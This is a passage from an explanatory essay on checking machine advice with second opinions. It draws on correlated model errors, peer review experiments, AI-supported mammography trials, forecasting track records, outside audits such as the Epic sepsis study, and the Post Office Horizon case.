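The joint-error formula explains why the gain was so small. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison using only families with more than one model, because the other two families each had a single, weaker model that appeared only in mixed pairs. With the first type of probe, the term due to correlation fell from 4.9% for same-family pairs to 3.8% for mixed pairs. The term due to the models' individual error rates stayed at about 5%, and changing the family does not reduce it.

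Kohli's results also give little reason to rely on brand names when choosing a model for a second opinion. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek.

Making the second adviser more accurate can help more than making its errors less correlated with the first adviser's. In the earlier example, two advisers with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.39 had a 5.1% chance of being wrong when they agreed. Lowering the correlation to 0.29 would reduce that chance to 4.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.39 but halving the second adviser's error rate would reduce it to 3.3%.

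### Getting a useful second opinion

Before asking anyone, the employer can use Goldman's second bracket to ask how this source would find out if the first answer were wrong. A second chatbot without the notice probably couldn't find out, but an official at the tax authority could if they asked where the office was. Four habits make a useful answer more likely.

1. Withhold the first answer. The employer should ask "When is my filing due?" and leave out what the assistant said. Models often adopt an answer that the question contains, and a busy accountant may also glance at a suggested date and find it reasonable. Either way, the second source becomes more likely to agree when the first is wrong, which is exactly what makes agreement worthless. The same applies to pasting in the first assistant's explanation, unless the aim is to have someone look for faults in it.

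2. Change the evidence or the method, and not only the model. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and made the models' answers more random, but the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. The employer would do better to consult the authority's current list of deadlines, or to have someone compare the notice with the office's address. It is also worth asking a human adviser where the date came from, since the accountant may have used the same assistant. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had started to follow chatbots and found no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule one out, and those forecasters were much more accurate than the models.

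3. Ask the opposite question. In one conversation, the employer can ask whether the deadline for the office has moved to the end of February, and in a fresh one, whether it is still January 31. A system that says yes to both is wrong at least once, and the employer can see this without knowing the right date. Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to find errors that two models share. If both accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", both have made a mistake. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't expose the rest, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is perfectly consistent. An assistant that had missed the fourth paragraph could say yes to February and no to January.

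4. Treat disagreement as a reason to look further. If two advisers are equally accurate and disagree on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right. With 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.39, agreement raises confidence in the first answer from 90% to about 95%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%. Asking a third chatbot to break the tie may only add another vote with the same weakness. The employer should find out why the answers differ. If one source mentions flooded districts and the other doesn't, the employer knows which part of the notice to read.

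## What peer review and medical second opinions catch

People who want a second opinion on a machine's advice often have an older practice in mind, either peer review or the medical second opinion. Journals ask other researchers to read a manuscript before publishing it, and patients take a worrying diagnosis to another doctor. Researchers have measured what both practices achieve, and the results help us decide which parts to copy when checking a machine's advice.

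### Errors planted in manuscripts

In an experiment published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied typically noticed two of the errors. Nobody noticed more than five, and 16% noticed none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports measurably changed the number of errors they found.

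Schroter and colleagues ran a larger version in 2008, planting nine major and five minor errors in papers that journals had accepted. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 *BMJ* reviewers read each of the three papers and found, on average, about 2.6 to 3 of the major errors. The papers described randomized trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that reviewers are not usually good at detecting flaws in such reports.

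A reviewer who finds two errors in eight misses any given error about 75% of the time. If reviewers never report errors that aren't there, a review that doesn't mention a particular error favors its absence by a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3. Someone who thought a paper had a 50% chance of containing that error would still put the chance at about 43% after one such review. Three such reviews would lower it to about 30% if the reviewers missed errors independently, but would lower it less if they tended to miss the same ones.

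These counts may understate how useful reviewers are to an editor, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the others. The counts matter more to a reader who assumes that reviewers would have caught any serious mistake in a published paper.

General training has done little to improve peer review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied widely between trials. A more specific aid worked better in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. Junior researchers using an online tool based on a standard checklist of what a trial report should contain spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. Incomplete reporting is easier to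 spot than faulty research, since a complete report can describe a bad trial. Still, an employer who asks an accountant "Which districts does this notice cover, and is my office in one?" will probably learn more than one who asks "Does this look right?"

### Two committees, one set of papers

In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, first tested whether two groups of reviewers would reach the same verdict on the same paper. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers at random into two groups, and had each group judge those papers separately (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In the final count, the two committees reached different decisions on 26% of the papers.

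Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. Committee members did not know that a second committee was reading the same paper.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected, or authors withdrew | 96 | 580 |

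The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. They agreed least on which papers to choose for special presentation. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

In the 23% figure, 118 papers count as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers. On the other hand, 50 papers had authors who replied only to the more favorable set of reviews, which may have led the committees to different verdicts on some of them.

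Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed both sets of reviews to the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they sided with their own committee, and in 7% with the other. In some disputes, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

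Disagreements about judgment and disagreements about fact call for different responses. Two careful people can differ over whether a paper is interesting enough, or whether the employer should hire a second bookkeeper, without either having made a mistake. But if they disagree about whether a proof or a filing date is correct, one of them is wrong. The conference's rule reflected this difference. It accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. Four recommended papers were rejected because of such flaws.

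### What reviewers do not attempt

Reviewers judge whether a paper's methods, results and conclusions fit together, and whether the work is new and important. They rarely rerun the analysis and almost never repeat the experiment. If a laboratory mixed up its samples, the manuscript might read the same as if it hadn't, so a favorable review is almost no evidence against that error (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Similarly, a second chatbot that reads only the first one's explanation might not be able to detect that the first one misreported the notice.

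Rerunning a study's calculations on the same data can expose arithmetic mistakes, but it would repeat any error caused by mixed-up samples. Catching that kind of error requires replication, in which another team repeats the study with new samples. The result then depends on whether the effect is real, and not only on what the first team wrote. Suppose that a real effect would show up in 80% of repeat studies and a nonexistent one in 5%. A successful repeat then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16, and a failed one divides them by almost 5.

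Many results that passed peer review did not appear again when researchers repeated the studies. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. A failed repeat does not prove that the original was wrong, because the new study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered. But the gap is too wide for peer review alone to be good evidence that a repeat study will find the same result.

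Replication is slow and expensive, so researchers reserve it for a small share of results. The filing deadline is easy to check independently because the employer can look it up in the authority's own list of current deadlines, without using the assistant's answer or its citation.

### What a second diagnosis shows

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and Beckman, 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after their primary care providers referred them to specialists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. According to HealthDay's *Second opinion yields different diagnosis for 1 in 5 patients* (2017), the specialists confirmed the first diagnosis for 12% of the patients, made it more precise for 66%, and gave a different diagnosis to about a fifth.

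Mayo Clinic explains that doctors often recommend a second opinion because the symptoms are unusual or the condition is complex. Difficult cases are therefore overrepresented among referred patients, so we can't conclude that a fifth of all diagnoses are wrong. Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have a wrong diagnosis, and their doctors refer 60% of those 40 but only 10% of the other 960. The specialist would see 24 patients with a wrong diagnosis and 96 with a right one. Even a specialist who never made a mistake would change 20% of these diagnoses, five times the true error rate of 4%. An employer who double-checks only the assistant's odd-looking answers would overestimate its error rate for the same reason.

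The study also does not show how often the specialist was right. Van Such and colleagues judged the first diagnosis against the specialist's final one, so every change counted against the referring provider. The specialist was probably right more often, having more expertise and perhaps new test results. Measuring how much more often would require comparing both diagnoses with later evidence, such as a biopsy or the course of the illness.

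### Two readers for every mammogram

Many breast cancer screening programs use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each set of X-ray images independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German version, where a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle difficult cases. If one reader flags a case, it typically goes to a consensus conference, where the group decides whether to call the woman back for tests. The second reader gives the program another chance to catch a cancer, and the discussion limits the number of healthy women it recalls.

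If a woman gets a clear result but a doctor diagnoses breast cancer before her next screening, the program counts it as an interval cancer. Some of these cancers were visible in the images but both readers missed them, while others were not yet visible. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers, despite double reading.

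### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could take over part of the second reader's work. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software gave radiologists decision support and scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

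*Augmentation or erosion* describes an early safety analysis of 80,033 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, which added two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

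| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI group also needed 44.2% less reading. That implies about 1.1 readings per examination instead of the usual two, so roughly one examination in nine went to a second radiologist.

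Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that this difference was not statistically significant, and a gap of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, which it did.

The benefit of the extra detections is less clear. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group. If most of those would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Most of the extra cancers were therefore either slower cancers caught at least one round early, which may make treatment easier, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The rise from 74% to 81% can't show which, because finding harmless cancers raises that share too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization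 on cancer screening* favors the first explanation, since most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. If that is right, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

In MASAI, the radiologists had the software's help while they read, so the trial did not test two independent opinions. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's result from the radiologists, and its software could send an examination to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and that AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both arrangements worked, so AI's success in screening doesn't depend on one way of dividing the task.

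Software can help here because it catches some of the cancers that radiologists miss. In the study that compared versions of an AI model on Norwegian examinations, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. By that measure, the update improved the software only on cancers that screening already found. A more accurate adviser is usually a better second opinion, but not if it improves only on questions the first adviser already gets right.

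A system that performs well in one setting may also need adjusting to perform well in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. Twelve sites also ran the system on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the past examinations that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the system flagged an examination.

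### Experts and models as judges of research proposals

Follow-up eventually shows which patients had cancer, but there is no comparable check on whether a research proposal deserved support, because most rejected proposals never go ahead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measured how well AI models could predict experts' preferences. Ten researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each researcher judged alone, discussed disagreements with a partner, and then revised the scores.

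Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences between a pair of proposals matched only 53% of the time. After the discussions, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of people outside the pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute the increase to the combination of discussing the proposals and counting only strongly held preferences, but there is little evidence in their figures that discussion helped by itself. Across all levels of confidence, agreement went from 53% to 49%. Among strongly held preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but each of those percentages is based on about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be chance.

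Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, problems that a conversation can fix. In 23% they disagreed about factual questions, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Talking may not resolve those differences, and even if it led to agreement, that would not show who was right.

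For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of those choices. The 19 models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. The best of 19 people tossing a coin for each pair would also be expected to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5's result was not luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

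Irrelevant factors also affected the models' judgments. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were given the researchers' rubric, which included a request not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

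The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal alone and four more discussing it. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts' choices may also be wrong, so a model that disagreed with them could have been right. But the scores limit how much someone can learn from a model's approval about what experts would think. At 60% accuracy, a model's preference has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, compared with about 3.3 for another researcher's.

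### What carries over to machine advice

The separate first judgment is the easiest feature to copy. Before rereading the assistant's answer, the employer can read the notice and write down which date applies to their own office. Mammogram readers and the researchers in TASTE both began with separate judgments, which preserve any disagreement long enough for someone to investigate it. MASAI did well without this step, but it used trained radiologists doing one narrow task. People who see a machine's answer first do not always judge it so well.

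Gathering separate evidence takes more effort than reviewing the same evidence again. A second radiologist looks at the same images as the first, and a peer reviewer reads the manuscript as submitted. A specialist can instead examine the patient again, and a team that replicates a study collects new data. An accountant who reads the notice is also reviewing the same evidence, so they could catch the overlooked fourth paragraph but not a later notice that withdrew the extension. Calling the tax authority could reveal both.

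The employer should also decide in advance what to do if the sources disagree. In screening, one flag is usually enough for a closer look, because a missed cancer does much more harm than a discussion. Similarly, filing by January 31 when the employer could have waited does little harm, while waiting by mistake costs 5,000. A sensible rule is to file by January 31 if any source gives that date, unless the tax authority confirms that the extension covers the office.

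Accountability is much harder to transfer to automated advice. A radiologist or an accountant can lose clients or a license over a bad mistake, whereas a chatbot faces no such penalty, and its maker may not accept responsibility for an individual answer. Accountability more clearly affects who bears the consequences of an error than how many errors occur. In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who had to sign their names found no more errors than those who stayed anonymous.

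The reasons for trusting the machine reader in MASAI also don't apply to a general assistant. That software did one task, a radiologist read every examination alongside it, and two years of follow-up showed which women had cancer. The employer's assistant answers questions on almost any subject, and usually nobody records which of its answers about deadlines were wrong.

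## Track records and outside audits

People can check how a source's earlier predictions turned out without knowing how the source makes them. They can do this even when it is too early to check the latest prediction, such as a five-day hurricane forecast on the day it comes out or a doctor's prediction that a patient will recover without surgery.

Suppose the employer thinks an assistant is equally likely to be careful, getting 1% of deadline questions wrong, or careless, getting 10% wrong. A careful assistant would answer 20 questions in a row correctly about 82% of the time, and a careless one about 12%. Twenty correct answers therefore raise the odds that the assistant is careful from even to almost 7 to 1, and a hundred would raise them to nearly 14,000 to 1. Under computational reliabilism, this kind of history is evidence that an opaque system is reliable.

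### The rule of three

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high a source's error rate could plausibly be despite a perfect record. If the source has made no errors in n independent cases, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

With an error rate of p, the probability of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

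(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The equation then becomes np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

A source with no errors in 100 cases could still be wrong about 3% of the time. If a mistake costs 5,000, the expected loss at that rate is 150 per answer. An employer who has had only twenty good answers can't rule out an error rate of about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

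The cases also have to be independent. If a test of 100 questions has ten on each of ten tax notices, an assistant that misreads one notice may get several answers wrong. If errors on the same notice have a correlation of 0.5, each group of ten questions is worth about 1.8 independent cases under the formula for effective votes. The 100 answers then count as roughly 18, and the limit rises from 3% to about 15%.

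### Accuracy or explanation

Some philosophers would give a good record more weight than an explanation. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that insisting on explanations could leave patients with less accurate systems. He would instead limit each system to specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

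Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion through computational reliabilism. They add that having good reason to believe a result doesn't settle what to do about it, so a doctor must still judge whether a treatment is right for the patient.

Critics doubt that people have to choose between accuracy and explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that simple models that people can read often do as well as complicated ones on data in well-organized tables. This objection is weaker for images and open-ended text. *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (Bjerring and Busch, 2021) objects that a doctor who can't explain a recommendation can't give patients the information they need to weigh it against their own values.

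A system can also have a good track record for a reason that makes it dangerous to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, written as readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could go home, it would have taken away the care that lowered these patients' risk. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it. They decided against using a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same pattern without anyone seeing it.

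London could reply that a system needs testing as people intend to use it, and that such a trial would have exposed the problem. But the trial might have harmed patients first, and reading the rule exposed the problem without that risk. Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a company can change a chatbot without changing its name, whereas aspirin remains the same compound.

### Hurricane forecasts

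A hurricane model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, now has a strong public record. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6, 2026.

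The AI model predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It had also beaten them at most time ranges in 2025. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength, and another tool, which blends several models and corrects their biases, did better than both.

This record is convincing because the forecasts were made before anyone knew where the storms would go, the actual paths were known within days, and someone outside Google scored both sets of forecasts on the same storms. In its own announcement, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), Google DeepMind claims that the model can give an extra day of warning. That claim alone would be weaker evidence, but the company also released the model openly, so outsiders can test it.

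A single success is much weaker evidence than a season's average, because when several models forecast every storm, one will sometimes be right by luck. One such success came with Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first showed it heading for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

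A model that predicts a storm's path well may not predict its strength well. In 2025, the European forecasting center's AI model predicted paths about as well as DeepMind's. But according to Lowry, it predicted strength worse than a forecast based only on the averages of past storms. In August 2026, the center introduced a correction that cut the strength errors to a third of their previous size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. The correction covers the model's single forecast but not yet its ensembles, the sets of slightly different runs that professional forecasters prefer. A user therefore needs to know which output a track record describes.

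Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast shifts between updates, which matters to people planning an evacuation. Computer forecasts can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, so the Hurricane Center changes its own forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had much smaller path errors than the official forecast but shifted far more at first. An official who has to move thousands of people may reasonably prefer the steadier forecast.

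### AI forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters predict the same events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

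| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant, but that does not prove the teams are equally good. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions in the spring tournament. The professionals could have been modestly better or the bots slightly better. Either way, the bots had greatly narrowed the 20-point deficit of a year earlier.

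Two things made the spring tournament a fair test. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It also chose the bot team by results on other questions, so lucky guesses on the questions used for the comparison could not get a bot onto the team.

The result applies to a team of ten selected bots and is much weaker evidence about AI forecasters in general. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and the top four individual forecasters were all professionals. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about next year's interest rates can't assume it would do as well as the selected team.

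The choice of human competitors also affects how good a record looks. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 who forecast most often, below the middle of that group. Newer bots have done better. In August, De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the leaderboard is public.

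### Easy questions, leaked answers and changed conditions

A high success rate means little without a comparison. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Suppose the tax authority extends 5% of its deadlines. An assistant that always gave the usual date would be right 95% of the time but wrong about every extension, so its record would be useless to the employer, who is asking about one.

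Leaked test questions inflate a model's track record. If a test's questions and answers were in the model's training text, the model may have memorized the answers. Suppose 40 of 100 test questions have leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 70% of the other 60. It would score 82%, but a user with a new question should expect a correct answer only 70% of the time. Questions about future events avoid this problem because nobody could have published the answers.

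Testers can also give away part of an answer. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the two were probably level. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that the test supplies the current market price. A program could score well by repeating that price.

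By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price they were given. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, which is necessary because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would pick out about 26 of 527 forecasters even if all of them were only as good as the price. The superforecasters did not clearly beat the price either, so AI may still have caught up with them, but a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict well without being given a market price.

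Even a fair track record can go out of date. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from what people searched for. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. They suggest that this was partly because Google's changes to its search engine affected what people searched for. Updating the adviser itself can also make its record out of date, since a new version may fix old errors and introduce others.

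For the filing deadline, the employer would want results on several hundred recent changes to tax deadlines that weren't in the training text. The results would need to come from the current version of the assistant, with the same search tools the employer uses. Probably no one has compiled such a record.

### What an outside audit adds

A company can compile a large record for its own system, but it also chooses which results to publish. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the company gives it 20 tests of 100 questions each. The best score would typically be about 95%, and publishing only that score would mislead readers even though it is real. An outside auditor can prevent this by choosing the test in advance and publishing the result whatever it is.

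*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is an audit of this kind. It tested software from the company Epic that hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level they tested, the software missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. An alert had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so it should have raised a doctor's suspicion only a little.

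The researchers needed the software's scores and the patients' records, which an outsider would not have had, but they did not need to see how the software worked. An auditor of a chatbot might similarly need the company's list of known errors and the dates on which it changed the model.

An audit's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can block the report's publication. Readers also need to know the methods, including what counted as an error and which cases the auditor left out, because otherwise the audit gives them little more than another assurance.

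### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

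- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls are working
- an independent external auditor who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board committee is weaker, with the companies saying they "will aim to" have it meet by the same January date to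 review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Hiring an auditor is not evidence that a system is safe. The public will learn something only if the auditors get enough access and the companies publish the findings. The audits are about dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so the employer would learn almost nothing from a favorable report about whether the system's advice on tax deadlines is reliable.

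### The Post Office Horizon case

From 1999, the British Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Many people went to prison for theft or false accounting.

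Courts presumed that the Post Office's Horizon computer system was working properly, and accepted assurances from its supplier, Fujitsu, in place of evidence about how it worked. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence in support of Horizon, but in 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office concluded that he had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office was still trying not to disclose when sub-postmasters took it to court in the late 2010s.

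There were also independent reports of the problem. Hundreds of sub-postmasters who didn't know one another had shortfalls they could not explain, but many later said the Post Office had told them nobody else was having trouble. This kept them from finding others whose reports would have supported their own.

The Post Office hired outside investigators, the accounting firm Second Sight, in 2012. Their first report, in 2013, described two faults that had affected 76 branches. But the Post Office was the organization under investigation, and it controlled both the investigators' access to files and their contract. They later complained that it was withholding files they needed, and it ended the contract in 2015.

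Horizon's apparent record was no better as evidence, because a conviction based on its figures could seem to confirm them, just as Vogel's driver "confirmed" her fuel gauge by reading it. Even a truly low error rate would not have justified the prosecutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system wrongly shows money missing in one monthly account in 1,000. Across 10,000 branches, that would produce 120 false shortfalls a year. If 80 sub-postmasters a year really stole money and all 200 shortfalls reached prosecutors, 60% of the cases would be the software's fault, even though the system was right about 99.9% of accounts.

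In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that overturned hundreds more. Some convictions involving an earlier system, Capture, remain in dispute. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a clear case that those convictions are unsafe.

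### The English rule on computer evidence

In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once set a stricter rule. A prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. The commission had relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by someone entering the wrong data, but Horizon's errors were often neither obvious nor caused by data entry.

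The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. If the defense can show that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that the software was working. But the prosecutor or the supplier usually holds the records a defendant would need, such as error logs.

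Computer evidence is now part of many prosecutions, including large numbers of driving cases, so a return to section 69 would slow the courts by requiring proof that every device worked. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) introduces a proposal from a group of lawyers and computing experts that focuses on disclosure. Anyone relying on a computer record would first hand over basic documents, such as logs of known errors and audit results. Courts could then reserve closer examination for systems whose documents gave cause for concern.

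Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for views on the presumption. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyzer readings. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and cites another case, in which a fault in the court service's own software caused evidence to disappear or seem to be missing.

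The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses. In September 2026, its page still listed the call for evidence only as closed, and the presumption remained in force.

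## How people check machine advice in practice

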